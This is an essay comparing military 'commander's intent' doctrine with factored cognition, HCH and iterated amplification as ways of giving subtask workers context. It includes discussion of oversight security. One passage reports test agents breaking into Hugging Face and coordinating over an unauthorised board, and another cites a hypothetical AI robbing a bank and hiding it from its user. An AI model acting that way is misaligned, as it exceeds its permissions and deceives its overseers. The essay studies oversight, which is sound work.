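# Passing the Overall Purpose Down a Tree of Subtasks or Keeping Each Subtask's Context Small

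## What each worker in a tree of subtasks is told

Task decomposition means splitting a large job into smaller pieces, giving each piece to a separate worker, and combining the results. Armies, companies and research groups have long worked this way. So do many recent AI systems, in which one program starts others to do parts of a job. Whoever splits the job has to decide how much to tell each worker about the purpose of the whole job.

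U.S. Army doctrine calls for subordinates to know the purpose behind an order, so that they can still act sensibly when the order no longer fits the facts. Factored cognition, a family of designs for supervising AI systems, instead gives each worker a small question that the worker can answer without knowing its purpose, so that somebody else can check the answer.

### The decomposition tree

A subtask may itself be too large for one worker, who then splits it again, so the subtasks form a tree. The original task is the root, and the pieces that nobody splits further are the leaves. Each node in the tree is one worker, human or AI, together with the subtask that the worker received. A node is the parent of the nodes it assigns subtasks to, and answers pass from child to parent until the worker at the root can complete the original task. In AI systems of this kind, engineers usually call the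 agent that splits the task the orchestrator and the agents it starts subagents.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) built such a tree at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* to train a language model to summarise whole novels. A fixed procedure cut each novel into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk. The procedure then joined neighbouring summaries, typically ten to thirteen at a time, and the model summarised each group. These two steps repeated until one summary covered the book.

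Wu and colleagues used the tree to reduce the cost of human judgement. Training of this sort needs people to say which of two summaries is better, and a person who judges a summary of a whole novel must first read the novel. They estimated that collecting data this way would cost more than fifty times as much per judgement. With the tree, a person compares two summaries of one passage, or of a handful of shorter summaries, and can ignore the rest of the book. Readers can also trace a doubtful statement in the final summary down the tree to the original text. About 5 per cent of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones, but the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. Wu and colleagues left open how many ordinary tasks people can split in this way.

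Investigators of AI behaviour now face the same shortage of reading time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Redwood Research, a non-profit group working on AI safety, put the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, and OpenAI gave outside investigators over a thousand transcripts. Three people did the work at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that nobody could have understood the material without relying heavily on AI tools. The agents that sorted and analysed the transcripts were about as capable as the agents under investigation,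 so the investigators had no stronger reader available.

### A vaccine trial

The wording of a subtask matters. Suppose a panel must say whether a 400-page report on a vaccine trial shows that the vaccine is safe. If each leaf reads four pages and each parent combines ten answers, the job takes a hundred leaves, ten nodes above them and a root. The worker at the root reads only ten short answers and none of the report.

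One leaf's pages include page 212, and its parent asks whether the table there adds up to the total in the text. The table sorts participants who had side effects by severity. Its rows add up to 312, which matches the text. But a footnote limits the count to participants who completed the course of injections, so the table leaves out people who withdrew after side effects, and they may include some of the worst cases.

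A leaf that knows the panel is judging safety may answer that the table adds up but leaves out participants who withdrew after side effects. If the leaf knows only the question, it will correctly answer "yes". Its parent combines this with nine similar answers and passes up a line such as "the tables on pages 201 to 240 are consistent". The root then reaches a verdict without knowing about the withdrawals, although no worker has made a mistake.

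The bare "yes" is easier to check, since anyone with page 212 can verify it in a minute. A checker of the fuller answer has to decide whether the leaf interpreted the footnote correctly, and whether withdrawals belong in a reply to a question about a sum. Checkability, the ease and reliability with which someone else can verify an answer from what the worker saw, falls as the answer covers more.

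Knowing the purpose can also distort a leaf's answer. Suppose one row of the table reads "severe, n.r.", where "n.r." could mean "not related" or "not recorded". A leaf with no stake in the outcome may well report that the entry is unclear, but one told that the panel hopes to approve the vaccine may read it as "not related". Its parent will then receive a finding that reflects the panel's hope. "The panel must judge whether the vaccine is safe" and "the panel hopes to approve the vaccine" both tell the leaf why it is working, and a parent in a hurry can easily write the second instead of the first.

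Combining the results of subtasks can also introduce errors. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute study the related problem of whether AI agents could do the research that shows a new AI system to be safe. One proposal for supervising work that people judge badly is to break it into subtasks that they judge well. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even work that looks routine contains many small judgement calls, and that someone can assemble correct results into a wrong conclusion, because results that share assumptions do not count as independent evidence. The vaccine panel would make this mistake if every table in the report excluded the participants who withdrew. Thirty leaves would each report a consistent table, and the root might be reassured by thirty answers that all share the same omission. Bowkis and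 colleagues think existing methods of supervising work by splitting it have no good solution to this.

### Instruction, purpose and situation

A parent can pass down an instruction, which is what the worker should do. It can also pass down the purpose, which is the reason for the root task and its intended result, and the situation, which is the facts other workers have found so far. A worker's context is everything it can see while it works, including whatever the parent passes down.

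Purpose and situation are easy to confuse, but moving the footnote shows the difference. Suppose the rule about who counts is on page 31, in a methods chapter that another leaf is reading. Telling the leaf reading page 212 that the panel is judging safety will not reveal the gap, because that leaf doesn't have the rule. Knowing the purpose might lead it to ask for the rule, but it would still need someone else to supply it. If the footnote is on page 212, the leaf already has every fact it needs and lacks only a reason to mention the rule.

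Army orders keep the three apart. The standard format for an order opens with a paragraph on the situation and follows it with one on the mission, and U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) asks that orders let subordinates understand the situation, their commander's mission and intent, and their own tasks. Guides for AI agents are less even in their coverage. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming agent, has a list of what every prompt to a subagent should state:

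- the exact question
- the files or sources the subagent may use
- the tools and actions it may use
- the form of the reply
- the criteria for success
- when to stop and report uncertainty

The list does not include what the answer is for, though a careful writer might work it into the criteria for success. The tool also offers a fork, a copy of the agent that inherits everything its parent has seen. A user who compared an ordinary subagent with a fork would therefore be changing what the worker is told about both the purpose and the situation, and could not tell which change made the difference.

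Wu and colleagues gave each summariser the preceding summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as would fit, because a passage from late in a novel makes little sense to a reader who has seen nothing earlier. This helped in early tests. Supplying the earlier text itself worked less well, because their models could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The summarisers were not told how their summaries would be used later. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model learned from people's preferences, each summary was rewarded separately, so the model gained nothing when a detail it had kept in a bottom-level summary proved useful higher up. That may be one reason why important details went missing, though the short memory of 2021 models is an obvious alternative.

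Experiments on AI subagents often vary what the subagents are told about the situation, and readers then take the results as evidence about telling them the purpose. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that writes an instruction for each subagent and, in a separate field, a selection of relevant findings from earlier steps. The paper tests this on fifty questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants whose questions require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Some subagents got no findings, some got the orchestrator's whole history, and some got the selection. The model, tools and system prompt stayed the same.

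Ruan and colleagues report that 86 per cent of answers were right without findings, 84 per cent with the whole history and 96 per cent with selected findings. Their scores by level of difficulty imply slightly different averages of 84, 84 and 92 per cent, or 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of fifty. Selected findings still did best by these scores, but only by four questions, a small margin for a sample of fifty.

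These results all concern facts from earlier steps. Ruan and colleagues attribute the weaker ones to missing findings from earlier steps in one case and too much irrelevant material in the other. They write that subagents in the no-findings setting received only an instruction, but their printed prompt template for GAIA subagents also includes the original question, "for reference", below the field for findings. If they used that template throughout, every subagent was given the root task, and the experiment did not test the effect of withholding it.

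*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses a similar design to write machine-checked proofs that a program does what its specification requires. In one set-up, the orchestrator can send out a new subagent with fresh advice or let an earlier subagent continue from its exact working record, so here too it chooses how much earlier work to carry over.

A test of purpose alone would give two leaves page 212 and the same question about the sum, but tell only one of them that the panel is judging safety. Any difference between their answers, including in how they read "n.r.", would then be the effect of knowing the purpose.

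### Two answers

The U.S. Army assumes that no plan for war foresees everything, that no single person knows enough to make every important decision, and that the leader on the spot often sees more than the headquarters that wrote the order. Commanders should therefore state their intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and the end state they want, so that subordinates can keep acting without further orders when events depart from the plan. The intent also sets the limits of their initiative. Subordinates should understand the intent two levels up. In the vaccine tree, this means a leaf should understand the purpose of the panel judging safety, not just that of its parent, which is checking tables. On this view, the leaf working on page 212 should know what the panel has to decide and should mention the withdrawals without being asked.

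Factored cognition aims to make each step checkable by splitting a hard question into self-contained subtasks that a person could solve correctly without knowing the wider task. For example, someone might work out one piece of a physics problem without learning that it had anything to do with physics. Each worker sees a question and perhaps the answers to a few sub-questions, works for a short time, and replies. HCH, an idealised version, is a tree in which a person answers a question with help from copies of the same process. Because workers share nothing except these messages, a reviewer can see what information went into each step and judge the step by itself. On this view, the leaf on page 212 should answer "yes" and stop. If the withdrawals matter, whoever split the task made the error and should have asked another leaf "which participants does this table leave out?"

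## Military doctrine on knowing the purpose two levels up

The rule that the leaf on page 212 should understand the panel's purpose comes from military doctrine, the written principles that an army teaches its officers and expects them to apply with judgement. Doctrine shows what armies prescribe, but it is weaker evidence that the prescription works. The U.S. Army supports its account of mission command with reasons and with stories from past wars, but does not compare units that knew the purpose with units that did not.

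The Army issued its current manual in July 2019 to clear up confusion over the term "mission command", which officers had been using to mean a philosophy, a system and a staff function. No later edition seems to have replaced it. An unofficial draft list of Army manuals, the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *ARCH CDA CANON ADP CROSSWALK* (2026), still gave the 2019 date in March 2026. The manual also implements a NATO agreement on the command of land forces.

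### What an intent statement contains

A commander's intent states a purpose and an end state, and may add key tasks. The purpose should be broader than the reason given in the unit's own mission. If a battalion's mission is to hold a bridge so that supplies can cross, its commander's intent should explain how getting supplies across helps the brigade above it. The end state is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation ends, for the unit itself, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians there. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground, and are not tied to a particular unit. The commander gives a purpose for each so that subordinates can still make decisions when the plan breaks down.

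All this should fit in a brief paragraph. The commander writes it personally and, where possible, delivers it face to face so subordinates can ask about anything unclear. Soldiers two echelons (levels of command) down should be able to remember it without the order in front of them.

Marine Corps writers have put more weight on the enemy. Downes (1993), then a captain in the Marine Corps Reserve, argues in *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* that the statement of intent should describe what the commander means to do to the enemy and how the enemy will behave as a result, and should leave out the actions of friendly units. He reasons that one big change in the situation can make a planned manoeuvre useless, but the effect the commander wanted usually remains worth achieving. He also thought that many commanders devised a manoeuvre first and then wrote an intent to fit it, so their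 subordinates learned nothing new from it.

In *Commander's Intent*, Army captain Dotterer drew on observations of companies in training to describe a related failure. Commanders gave such long guidance under the heading of intent that it was hard to tell from the concept of the operation, the plan for how the units would work together. A parent in a decomposition tree can make the same mistake. If its statement of purpose turns into a list of steps, the worker gets a longer instruction that still doesn't explain what the steps are for.

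### An order at three levels

In military doctrine, purposes are "nested" when each unit's task serves the purpose of the unit above. The Army asks for each commander's intent to nest within the intent of the commander two levels up. *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 monograph by Ryan, an Army major, describes how commanders work out their own mission by starting from the mission, plan and intent two levels above. A battalion commander therefore reads the division's intent as well as the brigade's.

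Suppose a brigade, which consists of several battalions, issues an order that its battalions and their companies then divide up:

- The brigade must keep the enemy's reserve out of a town until dawn, so that other troops can capture it.
- One battalion must keep enemy vehicles off the valley road, because the brigade expects the reserve to come that way.
- One company of that battalion must occupy Hill 40, which overlooks the road, by midnight.

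The company climbs the hill and finds that trees hide the road. If it knows only its task, it will occupy the hill and report success, much as the leaf in the vaccine trial answered "yes". If it also knows from its commander's intent that the battalion wants no vehicles on the road, it can abandon the failed method and take a position at a bend where it can see them coming.

Now suppose the hill has a perfect view, and at two in the morning the company sees the reserve turn off the road and head for the town along a forest track. The company is still meeting the battalion's intent, since no vehicle is using the valley road. It can tell that the battalion commander's plan has stopped working only if it knows the brigade's intent. The battalion commander may have nobody else in a position to see the reserve change course.

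Knowing its parent's purpose helps a worker correct its own method, and knowing the grandparent's purpose as well helps it notice when the parent has divided the task badly.

The Army's manual tells subordinates in the company's position to consider whether the benefit of acting outweighs the risk of upsetting the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. If there is time, the company should report what it has seen and recommend a course of action. This is escalation, which in a tree of subtasks means that the worker returns the subtask to its parent and reports that the instruction no longer fits. If the company cannot reach the battalion, or the chance will pass before an answer comes, it must act. When a subordinate is unsure whether to call or to act on a fleeting opportunity, the Army prefers action, provided it stays within the intent.

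Knowing both intents would not be enough for the company to decide whether to leave the hill. It also needs someone to tell it about the situation, because leaving might open the road to a second column, and another company may already be waiting beside the track.

Ryan reached a similar conclusion by asking what a subordinate needs to know in order to act without orders. In his first example, a force is about to break through an obstacle. One group is to provide covering fire, a second to open a gap and a third to pass through it. The second group is late, so the covering group starts opening the gap and the third group takes over the covering fire. They can do this because they know one another's parts in the plan, and they hardly need to know the brigade's purpose.

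In Ryan's second example, a large enemy force appears on the flank and the whole plan becomes useless. In the third, the leading company finds a way round the defences and could seize a bridge a few kilometres further on. In both cases, knowing the other groups' parts no longer helps, and the company needs to know the overall purpose and the results the commander must have. Ryan adds that the commander should name the result rather than the object. A company that knows the brigade must get troops across the river will take any bridge it finds, while a company whose orders mention one bridge may ignore another that nobody is defending.

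He also thinks that subordinates show initiative more often in the many small choices they make while preparing and fighting, with the radio working, than in heroic decisions by officers who have lost radio contact. The leaf's decision whether to mention a footnote is a similar small choice.

The Army justifies the rule in paragraph 1-23 of the manual, which states that understanding the intent two echelons up strengthens unity of effort and provides a basis for decisions at every depth of a formation. It adds that people who know what their commander wants are much more likely to act well on their own when something unforeseen happens. The Army cites no study for this claim about how people behave. The claim concerns understanding the intent in general, so even if it is true, it does not show how much the second level contributes.

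### Competence, trust and levels of control

The Army does not expect a statement of purpose to work by itself. Subordinates must be competent, and commanders should keep assessing them and delegate accordingly. Commanders and subordinates must also trust each other, because subordinates hold back if they think their commander will not support them after an honest mistake. They also need a shared understanding of the situation and the problem, which the Army builds through common training and a common professional language. This understanding fades, so commanders have to keep renewing it by talking to their subordinates.

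Trust of this kind takes time, and the Army admits that large wars do not allow much of it. When units regroup quickly, commanders must assume that newcomers meet a basic standard because they have had the same training. Marine Corps University's planning lesson *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent* teaches that the right length for an intent statement depends on how long the commander and the subordinates have worked together and how much experience they have. An orchestrator has no shared history with a subagent it has just started, although the two may be copies of one model and so have had the same training.

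The Army also varies how much freedom it gives units. Commanders are to set a level of control for each operation and keep adjusting it, based on factors such as the risk, the rules of engagement, the legal and ethical ambiguity, the unit's training and the amount of coordination required. Units breaking through a minefield or crossing a river together need close direction, because one that acts early or late can endanger the rest. In a pursuit, units can decide more for themselves. One operation can need both kinds of control. The Army wants precise timing while helicopters carry troops to a landing zone, but a looser plan for what the troops do on the ground.

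Even in a closely controlled operation, subordinates need to know the intent because they must act to achieve it when their orders stop making sense. The Army varies how far a unit may depart from its instructions but still expects the unit to know their purpose. A parent in a decomposition tree could likewise tell a worker the purpose but allow it only to report a problem, not to change the task.

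Australia has moved further from a single model. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) replaces what its preface calls "the unitary concept of mission command" with a spectrum from mission command to prescriptive command, and sets out factors for choosing between them. Its principles of mission command are the seven on the U.S. list plus an eighth, verification. The U.S. Army also tells commanders to check on subordinates, though not as a principle, and reminds them that they can delegate authority but not responsibility. The Australian manual adds a discussion of accountability to fill a gap in doctrine that an official inquiry into Australian forces' conduct in Afghanistan had identified.

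The U.S. Marine Corps is franker about what commanders lose by leaving decisions to subordinates. Its *Creating Effective Command and Control* argues that commanders should give up precision and certainty, which are unattainable in war anyway, in exchange for speed and agility. Many other tasks lack the conditions this argument depends on. Anyone who reads page 212 can be certain whether the rows add up, and the table will not change while they check, so a parent who gives up precision there gains little.

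### Checking that subordinates understood

A subordinate can misunderstand even a clearly stated intent, so armies use two short briefings to catch misunderstandings before the operation starts. Crissman (2022), in *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me What You've Heard*, treats these briefings and the intent statement as three linked techniques. In the confirmation brief, held soon after the order, the subordinate tells the commander what he takes the intent to be, what his own unit must do and why, and how its mission relates to those of other units. In the backbrief, held after he has done some planning, he explains how he means to carry out the task.

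The confirmation brief tests the commander's work as well as the subordinate's. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a commander explains that the brief lets him and his staff find gaps in their plan and conflicts with subordinates' plans.

The Army's manual reprints an older example of the same thing, an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded the Union armies, told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman and asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. In the part of his letter that the manual quotes, Grant had not mentioned this aim and had written only that all parts of the army should work together.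 He could see from the reply that Sherman had understood what that implied.

Someone can repeat a commander's words correctly and still misapply them when conditions are not as expected. An Army training guide, *Types of Rehearsals*, recommends the backbrief for clarifying intent but rates it below a rehearsal in which people physically act out the plan. It reports that 38 per cent of the task forces at the Army's training centres used backbriefs as their only rehearsal, and treats this as a fault. A manual appendix on planning artillery support, *Backbriefs*, also criticises relying on backbriefs alone, and warns commanders not to assume that the officer responsible for that support has understood the mission.

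In the vaccine tree, a confirmation brief would add one message. Before reading page 212, the leaf would send its parent a statement of what the question is for. If that statement were "to help the panel approve the vaccine", the parent could correct it before the leaf had to interpret "n.r.". This would protect the answer from errors caused by a misunderstood purpose, but it would not make the answer easier to check afterwards.

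### Why two levels?

The idea behind the rule is Prussian. After Napoleon defeated Prussia, its reformers concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that detailed plans lose their value after the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to give the objective and leave the details to subordinates. The German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888.

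These origins do not explain why doctrine specifies two levels. In *Commander's Intent* (1995), a history of the concept, Patterson found that German commanders shared their intentions as needed. They worried about secrecy and thought subordinates who knew too much of the overall plan might be distracted or lose heart when it changed. Eben Swift, the officer who brought the idea into American practice, wrote in 1906 that only the commander's staff needed to know his future intentions.

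Patterson also shows that the idea's long history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the U.S. Army took it twice from the same German tradition. The Army adopted it from German sources in 1905, had largely dropped it from its main manual by 1968, and brought it back in the 1970s and 1980s. Huba Wass de Czege, who led the writing of the 1982 manual, had not read Swift and based his definition on the German doctrine of his own day. It would be stronger evidence if two armies had arrived at the idea separately. General William DePuy, who directed the 1976 revision, came to see doctrine writing as a political exercise as much as an intellectual one.

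U.S. military sources have stated the rule differently. Wass de Czege's draft of 1982 asked subordinates to understand the intentions of their next higher commander and the mission of the force as a whole. By 1993 the Army's main manual stated that intent "must be understood two echelons below the issuing commander", in a passage quoted by Armchair General, a military history magazine. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* described the same rule as a duty of every Marine. A paper on mission command from the Joint Chiefs of Staff quotes doctrine that calls for thorough understanding of the commander's intent "at every level of command", without specifying a number of levels.

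Neither the Army's manual nor Ryan, Patterson or Downes argues for two levels over one or three. Downes comes closest when he describes an order as the superior's best assessment of how to achieve what his own superior wants. A subordinate who has to judge that assessment when conditions change needs to know what it was meant to achieve, which is a good reason to go beyond one level. But the brigade's order is itself an assessment of how to serve the division, so the same reasoning would also lead to a third level and a fourth.

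A better reason for stopping at two levels may be that a subordinate seldom sees anything that bears on purposes higher up. The company on Hill 40 can watch the reserve avoid the road, which bears directly on the battalion's plan. It is unlikely to see anything that bears on whether the division still needs the town, so knowing the division's purpose would seldom change what it does. Length is a poor reason, since another level would add only a brief paragraph. Secrecy could matter more, because each additional person who knows the higher plan could reveal it.

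A subordinate's view does not always fit this pattern. General Gordon Sullivan, the Army's chief of staff in the early 1990s, often said that the lowest-level commander might find himself acting at the strategic level. Patterson took this as a reason for every level to understand the highest commander's intentions.

The choice between these rules matters more as a tree gets deeper. In the vaccine tree, the root is two levels above the leaves, so the Army's rule gives every leaf the purpose of the whole job. In a tree with six levels, a leaf would know its grandparent's purpose but might not know that the whole job was to judge a vaccine. Under the 1982 draft, it would have known its parent's purpose and the panel's, but nothing about the levels between.

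## Why factored cognition keeps each worker's context small

Unlike the Army's rule, factored cognition usually tells a leaf worker only its own question. Ought, a non-profit research group, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on its board, worked out most of this design between 2016 and 2018. No language model of the time could do the workers' job, so they reasoned about trees of people, and their case rests more on argument than on measurement.

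### How a question passes through the tree

In Ought's design, each worker has a workspace, a page headed by one question. The worker can make notes on the page, ask sub-questions or answer the question. A different person takes each sub-question in a fresh workspace and may split it again. Every workspace comes with a budget that the worker divides among the sub-questions, which stops the tree from growing without limit. Ought planned for each worker to spend about fifteen minutes. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces.

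If those messages held nothing but short text, nobody could ask about a novel, because the novel would not fit in the question. Ought therefore let messages contain pointers, which are references to documents or to other messages. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. The vaccine panel's question might become "Does #1 show that the vaccine is safe?", where #1 points to the 400-page report, and the work might then run like this:

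1. The root asks which pages of #1 have tables of side effects, and gets back #2, a list of pages.
2. The root asks "Does any table in #2 leave participants out?" and passes on #2 unopened.
3. The worker who receives this asks one person about the first page on the list and another about the rest of the list, who splits it in the same way.
4. The leaf with page 212 opens it, reads the footnote and replies that the table leaves out people who withdrew.
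5. Each parent joins two short answers and passes the result up.

The workers in the third step handle the list mechanically and don't need to know anything about vaccines. Ought pointed out that such a tree can carry out any computation, since the workers could follow the rules of a programming language by hand. If a tree fails at a problem, it must be because people with a few minutes each did not come up with the right procedure.

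Ought hoped the workers in the tree could also find the procedure. A worker with a hard problem would first ask "What approach should we take to #1?" and then ask another worker to carry out that approach. In the vaccine tree, the root worker might begin with "How can a table of side effects mislead its readers?" Any statistician would mention missing participants, which leads to the question in the second step. The leaf worker then reports the withdrawals without knowing about the panel. But this works only if someone thinks of the omission before anyone opens page 212.

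### HCH and iterated amplification

Christiano proposed HCH in January 2016 as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement. He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build this, because no machine imitates a person perfectly. Christiano also described buildable versions, in which an algorithm predicts what Hugh would say, and noted that these can be no more capable than the algorithm.

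Iterated amplification approximates such a tree with machine learning. It begins with a small team, say one person and two assistants who answer sub-questions. The team is slower than the person alone but should give better answers, and this step is called amplification. Engineers then train a model to answer as the team does, which is called distillation. In the next round, copies of the model take the places in the team, and engineers train a new model on the new team's answers. The team always has three members, yet after twenty rounds the model approximates a tree of more than a million workers. This assumes that each model copies its team faithfully, which Ought thought in 2018 would need much better machine learning than anyone had.

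Ought later clarified that the final model learns to match the tree's answers, not to reproduce its steps. Wu and colleagues' book summariser works through its whole tree every time, so a reader can trace a sentence back to the novel, whereas a distilled model answers directly, and a reviewer can inspect only the small team that produced its training data. One reader of Ought's proposal asked why, in that case, anyone should split up a question that a person could answer whole. One reason is Christiano's concern about manipulation, since a person who sees the whole question may also see something designed to mislead them.

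### Checking one step

Because each worker has little time and works in isolation, its workspace is a nearly complete record of what it knew. An agent that has worked on a problem for a week has formed impressions that no record shows, and a reviewer would have to guess at them. Ought also argued that if people would endorse every step, a bad outcome could come about only through a series of endorsed steps. It called this a better starting point than training on results alone, though far from a guarantee.

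Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives an example of how splitting a question can go wrong. One worker answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, but the first answer is only an approximation, and the second worker treats it as exact and looks for whatever scores best against it. A reviewer who reads only one of the workspaces would approve it, because the mistake is in how the question was split.

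### More work without more reading

If every worker asks ten sub-questions and the tree has three levels below the root, it contains 1,111 workers. At fifteen minutes each, they do about 278 hours of work in total. Adding another level multiplies that total by roughly ten without giving any worker more to read. A purpose statement weakens this argument slightly because every worker has to read it, but a brief paragraph takes less than a minute. The argument supports keeping most of the report from most of the workers, but it is barely relevant to whether they should know why the panel wants it read.

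### Few enough messages to test

Christiano was most concerned with security. He uses "attack" for any series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the job. Suppose the vaccine's manufacturer had written a passage that persuades even careful readers that the withdrawals do not matter. Adding ten more readers would not help, because the passage would persuade them too. Christiano's remedy, security amplification, splits material so finely that no worker sees enough of it for an attack to work. Under this approach, called low-bandwidth oversight, each worker sees only a short, bounded message.

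A message of *b* bits can take at most 2^*b* forms. That is about 134 million for 27 bits, few enough for testers to try a large share of them, and more than 10^30 for 100 bits. Christiano estimated that ten people, each writing a query every thirty seconds in working hours, would produce about two million a year. At that rate, writing 10^30 queries would take about 5 × 10^23 years. He thought that people deliberately searching for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a test equivalent to 100 million random queries looked feasible. He felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 queries containing no attack and unsafe relying on the same for 10^30, but did not know at what size between the two it would become unsafe.

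Christiano's own measure is subtler than a count of bits, and it bears directly on purpose. He imagines a random process that produces queries, and counts a query as simple if the process is likely to produce it. If μ(Q) is the probability of producing Q, the complexity of Q is −log μ(Q). Half the time, the process first generates some other query and then picks one of its sub-queries. If every query has N sub-queries, a sub-query Q′ that could have come from parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on has

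μ(Q′) > (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

So Q′ is sure to be simpler than its actual parent as long as that parent has at most 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all possible parents. With sixteen sub-queries per query (N = 16), the limit is 1/32. This means each sub-query has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent, so that a reader could not confidently guess which query it came from.

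The sub-query "Do the rows of this table add up to the stated total?" easily passes this test because it could come from thousands of different audits. If it is preceded by "The panel must judge whether the vaccine is safe," it has few possible parents and probably fails. Christiano allows that a sub-query that fails may be simple for other reasons, but his argument no longer shows that it is.

The size of the statement of purpose matters too. If a parent chose from a fixed list of 32 purposes, it would add five bits to the message and give testers 32 times as many possible messages to consider. A free-form paragraph, like a commander's intent, could push a message past 100 bits by itself.

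Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one and expected a better one to replace it. He also warned that a group can misbehave even when none of its members does. Since the tree can carry out any computation, an attacker might write a document that leads honest workers, one harmless step at a time, to the result the attacker wants. Christiano had proposed a method of splitting tasks called meta-execution, in which workers handle pieces of an input through pointers and nobody looks at the whole. He later wrote that meta-execution could not work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

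### Errors that do not spread

If three workers answer the same question and each has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong roughly three times in ten thousand. Christiano's reliability amplification uses this effect to deal with rare lapses. In his example, each worker turns destructive on one day in a million, so two workers in a group are very unlikely to do so on the same day.

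The calculation fails when the workers share a weakness. Three copies of one person who read the same misleading passage may all make the same mistake, and their agreement then adds no evidence. Giving every worker the same statement of purpose can also lead to shared mistakes. A slanted statement, such as one expressing the panel's hope of approving the vaccine, could bias every leaf in the same direction. A neutral statement carries less of this risk, though it still directs all the leaves towards the same concerns.

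Keeping the leaves apart protects against errors that begin there, but not against those that begin in the parent. Workers who know only their own questions still share any flaw in those questions, as the thirty leaves that all reported consistent tables did.

### How much should a worker see?

Supporters of factored cognition have disagreed about how small a context should be. Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), identified two kinds of overseer in discussions of Christiano's work. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to work and can look at as much of the input as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a limited set.

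Saunders calculated that Christiano's range of 10^8 to 10^30 possible inputs allows 10 to 38 words of typical English, assuming fewer than three bits per word because ordinary text is so predictable. The same range allows two to seven arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 6 to 24 pixels in sixteen shades of grey, all of which are too little to hold the table on page 212.

A lookup table that lists a person's reply to each input could replace a worker with so few possible inputs. Saunders therefore argued that anyone who doubts that a large number of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could. People use their common sense only when they fill in the table. Saunders concluded that people would have to work out explicit methods of reasoning and the system would learn those, rather than learning to reason from people in the usual sense.

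A high-bandwidth worker keeps the advantages of being a person, such as noticing when a request makes no sense. Saunders thought engineers could try some version of this approach straight away. Its weakness is that one corrupted worker can corrupt others, and a larger tree is more likely to contain one. He therefore saw it as a possible stopgap for limited tasks. He also saw it as a useful trial, because if people cannot split a problem into fifteen-minute pieces, they will not manage to split it into ten-word ones.

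Christiano offered some evidence that tiny pieces can be enough. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue over what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, and supports this with simpler claims about lines and angles, until they disagree about a single pixel and the judge looks at that pixel. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. But three rounds among colleagues is a very small trial, and unlike the judge, the debaters could see the whole picture, so they always knew what the claims were for.

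Ought saw advantages in short messages for both automation and security, but it expected the best limit to allow messages somewhat longer than the one-sentence questions in its examples.

### Can workers use common sense on fragments?

Wei Dai made the most direct objection to small contexts in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), using translation as his example. People who know French well can't explain most of what they know and can use it only when they read French sentences, so if the tree gives each worker only a fragment, nobody can apply that knowledge. Christiano had already accepted this loss. He wrote that after enough rounds, the tree might contain no knowledge of French and could only produce advice to look words up in a dictionary. He called the remaining worker an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common queries.

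Dai argued that the same thing would happen to understanding and goodwill. Language is full of ambiguities that people with a shallow grasp of it often miss. Someone who wants to help also forms a picture of the person asking, using a lifetime's knowledge of people, and weighs the request against what that person values. Little of this can be put into explicit steps, so workers who see only fragments would take requests too literally. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't realise that he would object.

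The tree could try to learn these things from outside, by reading books or questioning people, but Dai thought this would bring back the original problem, because large pieces of material might contain an attack and small pieces would leave out what the tree needed to learn.

In a reply under Dai's post, Christiano distinguished mistakes from disloyalty. An AI that robs a bank because it misjudged the user's morals is incompetent, and he expected even a moderately capable system to avoid that error. He was more concerned about an AI that hid the robbery so that the user could not correct it. The small questions had to supply a core of reasoning that never worked against the user, even if the workers were not wise at the start. That core also had to become more competent as the tree grew, including at understanding the user and spotting ambiguity. Christiano agreed that a small core could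 not reliably detect ambiguities by itself.

Dai then asked what the people in the tree were contributing. He argued that if they cannot use their own sense of what others mean, they are performing mechanical operations, like transistors, and a programmer might as well write the program directly. Christiano answered that the right program might be far too slow to run, and that distillation could turn it into something practical. He added that people can do more with short messages than any hand-written code can. Dai conceded he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigibility". Christiano called Dai's objection "reasonable but not decisive", and both hoped experiments would settle more of the disagreement.

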